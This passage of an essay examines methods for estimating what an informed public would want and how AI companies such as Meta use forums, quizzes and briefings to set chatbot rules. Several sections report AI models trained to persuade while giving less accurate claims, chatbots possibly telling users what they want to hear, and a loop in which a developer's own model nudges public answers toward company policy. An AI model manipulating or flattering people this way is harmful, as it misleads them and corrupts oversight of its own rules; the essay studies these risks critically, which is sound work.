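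Screening therefore raises support by 12 points, but only 6 of them come from knowledge. The other 6 arise because group A makes up half of the public but 80% of the people who pass. In the equation, with *D* = 1 for group A, the values are roughly *a* = −0.85, *b* = 0.44, *c* = 0.44 and *d* = 0.37. Knowledge adds 0.44 to the log odds of support in group B and 0.81 in group A.

### How much opinion shifts

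Larry Bartels applied the method to six US presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using interviewers' ratings of how much each person knew. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from the estimate for a similar but fully informed voter. Much of this difference cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost 2 points better.

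According to Ahlstrom-Vij's *The case for modelled democracy* (2022), better-informed voters would not have chosen a different winner in any of the six elections. He expects larger effects where voters have more parties to choose from, and cites simulations in which better information would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

Policy opinions seem to shift more than election results. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, estimated informed opinion on policy questions from American surveys of 1988 and 1992. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that the average shift in Althaus's later book was 12.8 points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole. The estimated informed public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the limits of government. A shift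 of 6.5 points would matter little to a developer whose proposal has 80% support, but it could easily reverse a 53% majority.

Both researchers measured general political knowledge. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, looked instead at knowledge of facts relevant to particular policies, such as whether crime was rising and how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. He combined surveys with experiments that gave the facts to randomly chosen participants. Many Americans held views they would not have held had they known these facts. Measures of general knowledge did not adequately capture this effect, since a person can name every Supreme Court justice and still greatly overestimate spending on foreign aid.

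### Whose answers count in the estimate

Estimating avoids the main harm of screening because each group keeps its full share of the result, however few of its members do well on the quiz. Group B makes up a fifth of the people who pass the screen, but it counts for half of the estimate because it is half of the public. The estimate therefore gives proper weight to whatever makes informed members of group B less keen on the policy than informed members of group A.

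But the answers of less informed people may not affect the estimate at all. If all 80 uninformed members of group B supported the policy, raw support would rise from 44% to 72%, but the estimate would still be 50%. In effect, each informed member of group B counts as five people, and each informed member of group A counts as one and a quarter. Screening out the uninformed and then weighting the rest so that each group counts in proportion to its full size would give the same result.

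With a range of quiz scores, a rise in support among the lowest scorers can lower the estimate of support at full knowledge. Suppose equal numbers of people score 0, ½ and 1, and the researcher fits a straight line through their average support. If support for a policy rises by 10 points among the lowest scorers only, the line tilts, and estimated support at full knowledge falls by about 1.7 points, because knowledge now appears to turn people against the policy.

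Ahlstrom-Vij would reply that an uninformed person's answer can misstate what she wants. He imagines someone who chooses an economic policy because it cuts immigration, wrongly believing that this will help the economy. When she learns of her mistake, she will regret her choice in a way she would not regret a stranger's, because she acted against her own preference. This is persuasive about mistakes like hers, but a statistical model cannot identify the people who would feel that regret, and nobody goes back to ask them.

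### Differences that the survey did not measure

The estimate for group B assumes that its 80 uninformed members would answer like the other 20 if they learned as much. But the survey answers would be the same if the 20 mostly had office jobs that the policy would make easier, and knowledge had no effect on anyone in group B. Teaching the whole group would then leave its support at 32%, and the true figure for an informed public would be 46%, not 50%.

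Ingham and Wiens raise this problem about choosing competent voters, and statistical estimates have it too. A researcher can add type of job to the model, but only if the survey asked about it. Few surveys would ask whether a woman shares her phone with a violent partner, so the model would use the answers of women who don't to predict her informed view of chatbot histories. People who do well on political quizzes also tend to have stronger verbal skills, even compared with people of similar education. Setting everyone's quiz score to the maximum may therefore simulate stronger verbal skills as well as more knowledge.

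Ahlstrom-Vij answers that if the possibility of an unknown bias were enough of an objection, no election would be legitimate, since turnout and voting rules can distort results too. This is partly right, but a voter can be fairly sure that her ballot counted for the candidate she marked, whereas nobody can check what she would have said with a perfect score.

Researchers also have to decide which characteristics to hold fixed. Ahlstrom-Vij illustrates this with a 2017 British survey that asked people how they had voted in the 2016 referendum on EU membership. Among the people he analysed, 49.4% had voted to remain. He then used three models to estimate how they would have voted if fully informed.

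| What the model holds fixed | Estimated support for remaining | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic characteristics | 55.7% | +6.3 points |
| The same, plus party identity and union membership | 54.5% | +5.1 points |
| All of these, plus authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | +2.5 points |

The measure of authoritarian attitudes included support for the death penalty and for stiffer sentences. Holding these attitudes fixed in a model assumes that learning would not change them, yet participants in the 1994 Manchester poll became less keen on prison over a single weekend. But leaving them out may make differences caused by people's attitudes look like effects of knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave them out, but suggests averaging several reasonable models when people disagree. All three of his models still show a shift in the same direction.

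The three models used the answers of 1,467 of the 2,194 people surveyed. The rest had not voted, did not know how they had voted or had left gaps in their answers. These people probably knew less on average, so a method meant to include everyone can end up excluding some of them after all. (In a further model that allowed for people who did not vote, estimated support for remaining was 55%.)

Detailed models also need large surveys. The middle model estimated 67 quantities, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten people for each, or 670 in total. OpenAI's 2025 survey had about 1,000 participants, which would be enough by that rule. But outside the United States it had fewer than 40 people per country on average, far too few to estimate how knowledge affects opinion in each one.

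### Which quiz to use

The usual political quizzes ask who holds important offices or which party controls the legislature. Ahlstrom-Vij defends them by arguing that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others, so different quizzes should give similar results. But Gilens found that knowing the relevant facts about a policy had effects that general knowledge did not capture, which is a reason to doubt that this defense is enough.

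The choice of quiz could matter even more for AI. A quiz about how language models work would probably lower the estimate of informed support, going by the findings of Tully and her co-authors, while a quiz about a particular public service and its safeguards might raise it, going by the Norwegian deliberative poll. An analyst could therefore make the informed public look keen or wary by choosing between two honest quizzes.

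### Comparing estimates with people who actually learn

A single survey can show that informed people answer differently, but not that becoming informed changed their minds. Jasjeet Sekhon, in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, used surveys that interviewed the same people more than once. He matched Americans who became better informed during an election campaign with similar people who did not. The two groups had different voting intentions in September but voted similarly on election day. In Mexico, a newer democracy, differences between better and worse informed voters persisted.

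For US elections, this is hard to reconcile with the gaps that Bartels estimated. Sekhon suggests that American campaigns give inattentive people enough cues to vote like attentive ones. He does not conclude that they vote as they would with perfect information, since informed and uninformed people may make the same mistakes. He also thinks nobody can say who would have won if everyone had been well informed, because parties, candidates and the media would have behaved differently. There is seldom a long public campaign about how a chatbot should behave, so knowledge may affect people's answers to such questions more than it affects American votes.

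*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) is more encouraging. It used both the statistical method and a deliberative poll to estimate informed opinion among the same respondents, and the estimates were broadly similar. In both, knowledge strongly affected individuals' opinions but usually changed the overall result only modestly, with substantial shifts on a minority of issues. This is good evidence that the statistical method's estimates are not meaningless. But two methods can easily agree when most shifts are small, so a developer should look mainly at how well they agree on issues where opinion moves a lot.

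When a deliberative poll and a prediction of informed opinion disagree, it isn't obvious which to believe. Ahlstrom-Vij describes Althaus's argument that a few days of good information do not make someone well informed, because informed people have also developed ways of thinking that help them use new facts. On this view, a deliberative poll measures the opinions of a partly informed public. But its participants learned something and then answered for themselves, so on an unfamiliar question a developer has more reason to trust their answers than a prediction based on other people.

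### Brennan's simulated vote

Jason Brennan, who argues for epistocracy, proposes using these estimates to govern. Under his *enlightened preference voting*, every citizen may vote, and voters would give their choice, their demographic details and their answers to a quiz on basic political knowledge. The government would then estimate what a public with the same demographic make-up would have wanted if it had passed the quiz. It would publish the raw data so that newspapers and political scientists could check the calculation.

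In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), Brennan argues that the complaint about unequal knowledge also counts against ordinary elections. Richer people and members of ethnic majorities already vote at higher rates, so they have more influence even where everyone has one vote. Because his system corrects for demographic differences, he ranks it above compulsory and voluntary voting on this measure. López-Guerra's enfranchisement lottery comes second, and a system that restricts the vote to people who pass a test comes last.

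The correction deals with influence between groups that the government has measured, but within each group, informed members would still have most of the influence. In an election, the choice of model could also decide the winner. If raw support for remaining in the European Union had been 46% and the shifts the same, Remain would have won with 51.1% under Ahlstrom-Vij's middle model and lost with 48.5% under the one that included authoritarian attitudes. Publishing the data would let outsiders check the arithmetic, but they could still disagree about which model was right.

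Ahlstrom-Vij supports a similar system but denies that it is epistocracy, since everyone takes part. He would replace the ballot with a long interview about people's views and knowledge, and he expects voters to accept the results because someone has listened to them. Some might, but others might not if they spend an hour explaining their opinions and the government then tells them that people like them really want the opposite.

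### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed a far more ambitious estimate in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that the goal of an AI system powerful enough to reshape the world should be to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In his proposal, the system should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. "Volition" means this idealised wish, not what a person asks for now.

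In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is B. Regression models and deliberative polls try to correct roughly this kind of mistake. Yudkowsky's definition also involves changing how well people think, what kind of people they are and what society they have lived in.

One attraction of the idea is that programmers would not have to write their own morality into the system. Yudkowsky wanted to leave room for moral progress, since if the ancient Greeks had fixed their values in a machine, they would have preserved slavery. He also wanted to give people less reason to fight over who builds the system. If it would look for everyone's volition no matter who built it, a rival group would gain little by building it first.

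The result would be hard to check. If the system predicted that a wiser humanity would want something almost everyone now finds repugnant, the prediction could be a moral discovery or a programming error, and the people judging it would by definition be less wise than the people it describes. Yudkowsky considered letting a final human judge review the predicted outcome and veto it, but not change it. A veto could prevent an obvious disaster, but it might also block the moral progress that the method is meant to allow.

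The definition also doesn't settle how to extrapolate. In the earlier example about alerting parents when a teenager mentions self-harm, Ben favoured alerts because he believed in a parent's right to know, and Carla opposed them because she valued privacy. Ben may come to agree with Carla if he first hears from teenagers whose parents threw them out, but Carla may come to agree with Ben if she first hears from a mother who learned too late that her son was in danger. Both sequences add true information, yet they lead to agreement on opposite policies. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the system should extrapolate people as they would wish, but the system needs a method of extrapolation to find out what they would wish. Critics of full-information theories raise the same problem for a single person, and here the choice of method would affect everybody.

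Yudkowsky later said the idea was too complicated to be the goal of the first very powerful AI system. For a developer writing rules for a chatbot, the idea is most useful as a warning that the phrase "if they knew more" leaves many choices open.

### Language models as simulated citizens

Developers can attempt something similar more cheaply with language models. They can give a model a description of a person, or a transcript of an interview with that person, and ask how the person would answer a survey. They can then add briefing materials and ask again, or have several simulated people discuss the question.

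Models can imitate raw preferences fairly well in some tests. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer a long-running national survey in each person's place. The model matched people's answers 85% as often as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

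That figure can give too favourable an impression. If 90% of people support a rule, a model that predicts "support" for everyone will be right 90% of the time, even though it can't identify who disagrees. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), led by researchers at Columbia University, used a harder test, comparing people with their simulated versions in 19 new studies. Across 164 measures, the average correlation between a person's answer and the simulation's was only about 0.2, a correlation that accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The simulated people also differed from one another less than the real ones did.

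Simulated discussion has a related fault. *DEBATE* (Chuang and colleagues, 2025) compared about 2,800 Americans' conversations on 107 controversial topics with conversations among language models role-playing those people. Without extra training, the simulated groups moved towards agreement more than the human groups did. The small groups in Manchester showed no general trend towards agreement. A developer that relied on simulated deliberation could therefore mistake a model's tendency to agree for a public consensus.

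To show that a model can predict informed opinion, researchers would need to give it the briefing from a deliberative poll and the participants' answers from before they deliberated, then compare its predictions with the answers participants gave afterward. The poll should be new, because models may have been trained on the published results of old ones. The model would also have to be more accurate than a forecast that opinions would stay the same. At Meta's 2023 forum, that forecast would have been about right for most proposals, so a model could score well overall and still miss the few on which people changed their minds.

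## Who decides what counts as understanding enough

Every way of giving informed opinion more say depends on somebody's definition of "informed". Someone has to choose the topics, the facts and arguments in the briefing, and the experts who answer questions. If there is a quiz, someone also has to write it and set the passing score. In most consultations about AI so far, the companies that wanted the advice have made some of these choices.

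### What the companies chose and what outsiders checked

| What somebody has to decide | Meta's forum, October 2023 | Industry-wide forum, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which topics to discuss | Two Meta teams, with Stanford | Drawn from questions the companies faced in building AI agents |
| What goes in the briefing | Meta, Stanford and outside experts | Stanford's announcements name no authors |
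| Whether the briefing is fair | An advisory committee | Academics and non-profit groups |
| Who answers questions | Experts, many from the advisory committee | Experts, some of whom had vetted the briefing |
| What quiz score is enough | No pass mark | No pass mark |

Democracy Technologies, an online publication that observed the 2023 forum, reports that Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford. Meta also picked the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. Participants got a 50-page information pack and could question a panel of six experts.

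The outsiders' main job was to check the pack, which guards against false or lopsided claims. But a committee that vets answers has little influence over which question people discuss. Meta considers a topic suitable for a forum if it matters to society, involves hard trade-offs and is broader than a single product. So participants can say how a kind of product should work, but are unlikely to be asked about a particular launch. In the forum on AI glasses, for example, none of the 27 proposals about recording and control was to not sell the glasses.

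*Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) makes this complaint about participation in AI generally. It argues that most projects assume a system should exist and ask people to improve it. Canning Malkin, who studies citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that public bodies similarly put a "ceiling" on deliberation before anyone has selected the participants. In the companies' defence, a forum can't discuss everything, and advice about a decision that nobody is making is wasted.

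The 2025 forum spread control among six companies, so no single one could easily shape it around its own product. But the companies still shared interests. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* lists the forum's expected benefits as a better fit between products and the market, trust and legitimacy with users, and stronger relations across the industry. These benefits don't require a slanted briefing, but they give all six companies a reason to prefer questions about how to build agents over questions about whether to release them.

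The reviewers were not entirely separate from the organisers either. The non-profit Collective Intelligence Project advised the forum and helped to vet the briefing. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* also describes it as joining Stanford and the companies in convening the public. That doesn't show the briefing was unfair, and other reviewers, including academics at two Indian institutions, had no such role in the announcements. But a reviewer who helped to launch an event may find it awkward to object to its materials. The overlap between reviewers and experts is probably a bigger problem, because reviewers who don't notice that the briefing omits an argument may well overlook it again when a participant asks what is missing.

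### Whether the results changed any products

Critics suspect that companies consult the public mainly to look good. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* calls participation in AI governance "a grand performance". In interviews for *Going public* (2023), two staff members at commercial AI labs shared the worry, bringing up "participation washing" without prompting. One recalled that earlier efforts could come down to "Oh, yeah, we talked to some Black people." *Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that even sincere consultations do little to change the balance of power between companies and the public.

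Before the 2023 forum, Meta made no commitment about how it would use the results. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reported only that teams were reviewing the findings to help plan future work. By March 2026, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credited the forum with influencing how its chatbots remember past conversations, how it notifies users about AI features, and its decision to give AI agents a more neutral style by default.

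The best evidence comes from an earlier forum about bullying in virtual reality. Meta says the forum played a direct role in the addition of "mute assist", a tool that detects speech automatically in public virtual worlds. Outsiders can check whether this feature exists, but only Meta's staff know whether the company would have built it anyway. The claim about memory is weaker. Meta cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations if people know about it. Most American participants already favoured this before the weekend, so the company would have learned much the same from an ordinary survey. The result also suits a company that wants to personalise its products.

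A harder test is whether a company changed anything because of an inconvenient result. Most participants in the 2023 forum, for instance, wanted chatbots to offer friendship but not romance. In August 2025 the news agency Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had permitted chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them. Whoever wrote the guidelines evidently had not treated the forum's result as a constraint. Alice Siu, who helps run the forums at Stanford, took the reporting as a reminder that a few people still write such rules in private. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), she concludes that voluntary experiments by companies "aren't enough".

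Meta has responded to some of the criticism by promising to publish more about how it uses the results and to support independent researchers who will evaluate the data, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Stanford also planned calls with participants in every forum since 2022 to tell them what had happened. So the charge that the forums are only for show seems too strong. But Meta's updates list the findings it acted on, and its page on the 2025 industry-wide forum names no product changes. OpenAI was more forthcoming in one respect when it reviewed its 2025 survey, because it published two popular proposals it had set aside.

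### How much the wording of a briefing matters

Experiments on framing show how much the writer of a briefing can influence readers' choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. When the certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When it was described as letting 400 die, 22% did. Both descriptions were accurate, so fact-checking would not have ruled out either one.

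Hearing opposing arguments can make people's opinions depend less on how an issue is presented. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), found that people who heard one argument about an issue moved towards it, while people who heard opposing arguments were more likely to take the side that fitted their existing values. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had participants read an article about campaign finance that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The article's slant continued to affect people who then talked only with others who had read the same version, but its effect disappeared among people who talked in mixed groups.

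These results are encouraging for deliberative polls, which present arguments for and against and mix people who disagree, but they are less reassuring about what a briefing leaves out. In the mixed groups, somebody had read each version of the article, whereas everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing. If the briefing doesn't mention that a visible chat history can endanger someone with a violent partner, the group will hear about it only if a participant happens to know and is willing to say so.

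### A pass mark for the 2023 forum

Meta's 2023 forum did not exclude anyone for lack of knowledge, but participants took a five-question quiz before and after the weekend. The briefing contained all the answers. The quiz scores make it possible to examine what effect a pass mark would have had.

| Correct answers after deliberation | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
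| A way of using chatbots | 45.2% | 45.1% | 63.0% | 76.0% |
| Challenges of using them | 26.3% | 43.4% | 46.6% | 63.4% |
| How they work | 36.5% | 49.4% | 46.8% | 37.3% |
| What "hallucinations" are | 32.7% | 60.0% | 45.5% | 49.6% |
| What data language models train on | 27.3% | 41.3% | 21.2% | 24.4% |
| Average number right, out of 5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Average before deliberation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

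(A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact.)

Participants learned something, but most would have struggled with any demanding test. If organisers had counted only people who could pick the accurate description of how chatbots work after a weekend of learning, they would have excluded 63% of the Americans and 51% of the Germans. In Brazil, the share who answered this question correctly fell slightly, from 38.2% to 36.5%. Requiring full marks would have left at most 24% of Americans and 21% of Spaniards, because only that many got the hardest question right.

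These percentages are not enough to work out how many Americans would have reached a pass mark of three out of five. If a few people got all five questions right and everyone else got two, 17% would have passed. If the correct answers were spread so that as many people as possible got at least three, 84% would have. An organiser that wanted to use a pass mark would therefore need to publish how many people got each score, as well as how many got each question right.

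The choice of questions matters as much as the pass mark. Americans did much better than Germans on the uses and challenges of chatbots, but Germans did better on how chatbots work, what hallucinations are and what data chatbots are trained on. Which group looks better informed therefore depends on whether the quiz covers practical use or the technology.

A stricter quiz would also have changed which opinions counted. Chang and colleagues found that people who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious about the proposals than people who had. Non-users would presumably find questions about what chatbots are used for harder. In Brazil, participants with at most a primary education were more willing than others to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Even if nobody learned anything from the quiz, screening out many of these participants would have made informed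 Brazilians look more protective of their privacy.

### What a knowledge quiz measures

Some people answer quiz questions correctly by guessing. Suppose the pass mark is three out of five, and Omar and Lucy each know two of the answers. The other three questions have four options each. If Omar guesses on those and Lucy ticks "don't know", he has a 58% chance of passing and she is certain to fail, even though they know the same amount.

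Men are more likely than women to answer like Omar. Jeffery Mondak and Mary Anderson, in *The Knowledge Gap* (2004), estimated that about half the difference between American men's and women's scores on political quizzes came from men's greater willingness to guess. At Meta's 2023 forum, support for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, was about 20 points higher among American men than women. If three men passed for every two women, support among those who passed would be 2 points higher than in a group with equal numbers of men and women. The distortion is small, but the organisers would mistake it for an effect of knowledge.

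Guessing also makes the forum's own results harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues noticed that on questions with a single right answer, scores rose most where "don't know" answers fell most. They suggest that participants were gaining new knowledge rather than correcting false beliefs. They are probably right about hallucinations, where the German score rose by 20 points. Where gains were smaller, some participants may just have become confident enough to guess.

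Scores also depend on effort and subject matter. In *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* (2008), Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia gave political questions to more than 1,200 Americans. Offering a small payment for correct answers, extra time, or both raised the number of correct answers by 11% to 24%. This suggests that some people who would fail an ordinary quiz can find out what they need to know when they have a reason to. In *What Do Women Really Know?* (2010), Dietlind Stolle and Elisabeth Gidengil asked Canadians about government services and benefits as well as the usual questions about politicians. Compared with men, women did much better on the practical questions than on the usual ones.

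Even a perfect measure of knowledge would be useful only if the knowledge were relevant to the question. Knowing how a chatbot generates text matters for some of the proposals. For example, someone who believes that a chatbot loves her may judge romantic chatbots differently once she understands how it produces its replies. The relevant facts for the proposal about secretly using past conversations are what the company stores, who can see it and whether the user can delete it. Hardly any technical fact matters for deciding whether an entertaining character may be offensive. In the Stanford lab's forum on AI glasses, only 13.4% of participants could say what kind of data language models use, even after deliberating, but they did not need to know this to have a view on filming strangers.

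A developer could include a fact in a quiz only if getting it wrong could lead someone to support a policy that defeats her own aims. If a participant supports saving conversations because she wrongly thinks nobody else can read them, the developer should correct her and ask again. That serves her better than discarding her answer because she fell below a pass mark.

### What affected people know

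Some relevant knowledge comes from experience and is hard to test in a quiz. A blind woman knows when she would want AI glasses to read signs to her without being asked. A man who has lived with police attention knows what it is like when strangers record him. People who write quizzes tend to ask about what they already know, and they may not know these things.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to draw on this kind of knowledge in *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They asked members of four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to discuss examples of language model responses, then used the discussions to work out what norms participants thought the models should follow. Participants did not have to show any technical knowledge. The researchers found that examples helped bring out views that people might not have put into words if asked for an abstract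 rule.

This reverses the usual arrangement, in which experts inform the public. But someone at the company still had to choose the four groups, and small discussions can't show how common a view is within a group, let alone outside it. Members of the same group also disagree, as the women who had considered abortion did in the moral graph study. Experience is therefore a poor basis for giving someone extra votes, but organisers have very good reason to involve people with experience before anyone votes, when they are deciding what the briefing and the quiz should cover.

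### How little the law asks of voters

Courts that still allow a test of a person's capacity to vote set a very low standard. Maine's constitution used to deny the vote to people under guardianship because of mental illness, and the state's voters had twice rejected proposals to change this. Three women affected by the ban sued, and in *Doe v. Rowe* (2001) a federal court ruled that it violated the US Constitution and federal disability law. The court accepted that a state may deny the vote for lack of capacity, but only to people who cannot understand "the nature and effect of voting" well enough to make a choice.

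Paul Appelbaum, Richard Bonnie and Jason Karlawish turned this standard into a short interview, the Competence Assessment Tool for Voting, or CompACT-V. An interviewer asks the person to imagine an election for governor. The person explains how people will choose the governor and how the winner will be determined, then chooses between two candidates whose positions the interviewer describes. In *The Capacity to Vote of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease* (2005), they tested the interview on 33 patients. Most of those with mild dementia did well, those with severe dementia did badly, and those in between varied. The interviewer also asks about the reasons for the choice and how it might affect the person's life, but the court's standard doesn't require good answers to these questions or knowledge of what the candidates' policies would do.

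The body that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects even this. In *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013), it considered a complaint from six people with intellectual disabilities who had lost the vote when courts placed them under guardianship. Hungary had since replaced its automatic ban with individual decisions by a judge. The committee held that individual assessment was still discrimination, because it denies someone a political right on account of a disability. In its view, the state should help people vote, for instance with easy-to-understand materials, rather than test them. A helper may enter their own choice for a person who cannot form one, but testing the voter is an indirect way to prevent that.

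A consultation could borrow the Maine standard. Participants would need to understand that a company is asking how its chatbot should behave and that their answers may influence it, and be able to state a preference. Hardly anyone would lack the ability to meet this standard, but some might fail it because the organisers hadn't told them enough. Democracy Technologies noticed that some participants in the 2023 forum were confused about why Meta was consulting them and what would happen with the results. They couldn't have explained the effect of taking part, because Meta had not yet decided what it would be.

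### AI systems as teachers

An AI system could brief far more people than a panel of experts can, and answer each person's questions. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* that talking to a chatbot taught people about as much as searching the internet themselves. The chatbot at the forum on AI glasses drew only on the vetted briefing. This reduces the risk of new false claims, but the chatbot still selected which parts of the briefing to present and how to word them.

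Persuasive systems can look like good teachers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 19 models with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The effective methods made models offer more information but also made that information less accurate. A participant who leaves a conversation with a long list of claims may feel well informed even if many of them are wrong.

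*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard for telling helpful influence from manipulation. The researchers assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six models released in 2025. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted with it about travel. Everyone rated policy proposals on their assigned topic before and after the conversation. The researchers then compared the average changes in ratings on 65 proposals with the changes in four earlier deliberative polls.

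Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. This pattern was statistically significant for questions about both American politics and AI, and it did not appear among people who talked about travel. The six models had similar effects. The polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans about 0.3 points closer together on a 0-to-10 scale, but the conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given answers that people wanted to hear, though they did not test this.

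This is encouraging evidence that ordinary chatbots are not moving people's opinions in strange directions, but it is weaker evidence about how far they move them. Suppose a deliberative poll moves opinion on three proposals by +0.2, 0 and −0.4 points. A model that moved them by +1.5, +0.5 and −1.5 would correlate perfectly with the poll, even though its effects are five times as strong and it also adds half a point of support to every proposal, from which a company could profit a good deal.

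Meta helped choose the questions now used to judge chatbots, including its own model, Llama 4 Scout, because half of the 12 topics came from its 2023 forum. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to select the information in a briefing, and that a model could sometimes inform people better than a poll did. They recommend looking closely at any difference that would benefit the model's developer.

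If a developer uses its own model to brief the people who set the model's values, the current rules influence how the model explains things, the explanations influence people's answers, and the answers determine the next rules. How much harm this does depends on where the model's slant comes from. Suppose that people with a neutral briefing would rate a rule 4 out of 10, the company's current policy corresponds to an 8, and the model's briefing moves people's ratings a quarter of the way towards the policy. They answer 5. If the company adopts that answer and retrains the model, the next group will answer 4.25 and the one after that about 4.06, so the error shrinks each round.

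If the slant comes from something that the answers don't change, such as the company's commercial interests, the model will keep pulling towards 8 and every group will answer 5. If people also use the chatbot in everyday life, so that each group starts where the last one finished, the answers will rise from 5 to 5.75 to about 6.3 and continue towards 8. The company would see the public agreeing with it more each year and could sincerely conclude that it was listening well.

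AI systems may also take over other parts of a consultation. Meta's staff have begun working with Stanford on tools that pick out themes from discussions as they happen and help participants engage with the experts, so a model could influence which concerns the experts hear. At the forum on AI glasses, 20% of participants agreed that the online platform had sometimes tried to influence their group. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tests AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. Most of the 746 people who tried this would rather have taken part themselves, but they preferred being represented by agents to giving their views to a single AI model. Agents had more influence when instructed to be wordy or uncooperative. Prabhu suggests that agents could discuss confidential information that a company can't share with the public, but then nobody outside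 the company could check the briefing, and the people represented could not tell why their agents had changed position.

### Safeguards against the organiser

A company could let its critics write part of the briefing. A privacy group might write the case against saving conversations, and the company the case for it, with each side allowed a short reply. This works better than asking a neutral reviewer to imagine what critics would say. It doesn't help people whom no organisation represents, so organisers also need to consult more people before they settle the agenda. *Can Deliberation Overcome Its Extractivist Tendencies?* describes a 2020 online town hall about COVID-19 in Latin America that did this. Its 18 organising groups put out an open call, and residents, officials and community leaders helped set the questions over 12 planning sessions.

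The easiest safeguard is to publish the results from before and after the event, along with those of a control group. Chang and colleagues published both, so outsiders could tell that many of the changes among American participants in 2023 were no larger than the control group's. For its poll on Colorado's AI law, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab posted the briefing alongside the final report, so readers can judge what participants were told. However, publication exposes a slanted briefing only after the event, and only to readers who notice the slant.

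Organisers could measure how much a briefing's slant affects people's answers by giving randomly chosen groups different briefings, one approved by the company and one by its critics. If both groups reach the same answer, nobody has to decide which briefing was fairer. Otherwise, the gap shows how much the "informed opinion" depended on the choice of briefing. But detecting a small difference takes many participants. With 400 people split in half, support would have to differ by about 10 percentage points to stand out from chance, or somewhat more because people in the same discussion group influence one another.

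An independent body could run the whole event, including the choice of topics, which the other safeguards mostly leave to the sponsor. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could ask whether companies should build a system at all. It would still need money and somebody to write its briefings, and a company could ignore its conclusions unless a law or contract required otherwise. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that any arrangement has to be representative, transparent and accountable. A company can make its own forum representative and transparent, but it can't hold itself to account.

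A right to contest would let outsiders point out mistakes that everyone involved had missed. Before the event, anyone could challenge a claim in the briefing and get a written answer that participants would also see. Afterwards, people affected by a rule could bring evidence that the forum never considered, and someone other than the company's product team would decide whether to reopen the question. The woman with the violent partner could object to a visible chat history even if no organiser had considered her situation.

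Meta already has something like this for decisions about individual posts and accounts. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds through an irrevocable trust, can overrule the company on whether content stays up. The board's broader recommendations are not binding, and Meta was criticized for not following one to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia. AI companies would probably make the same distinction. A company might accept binding rulings on whether a briefing was accurate long before it accepted them on how its chatbot should behave.
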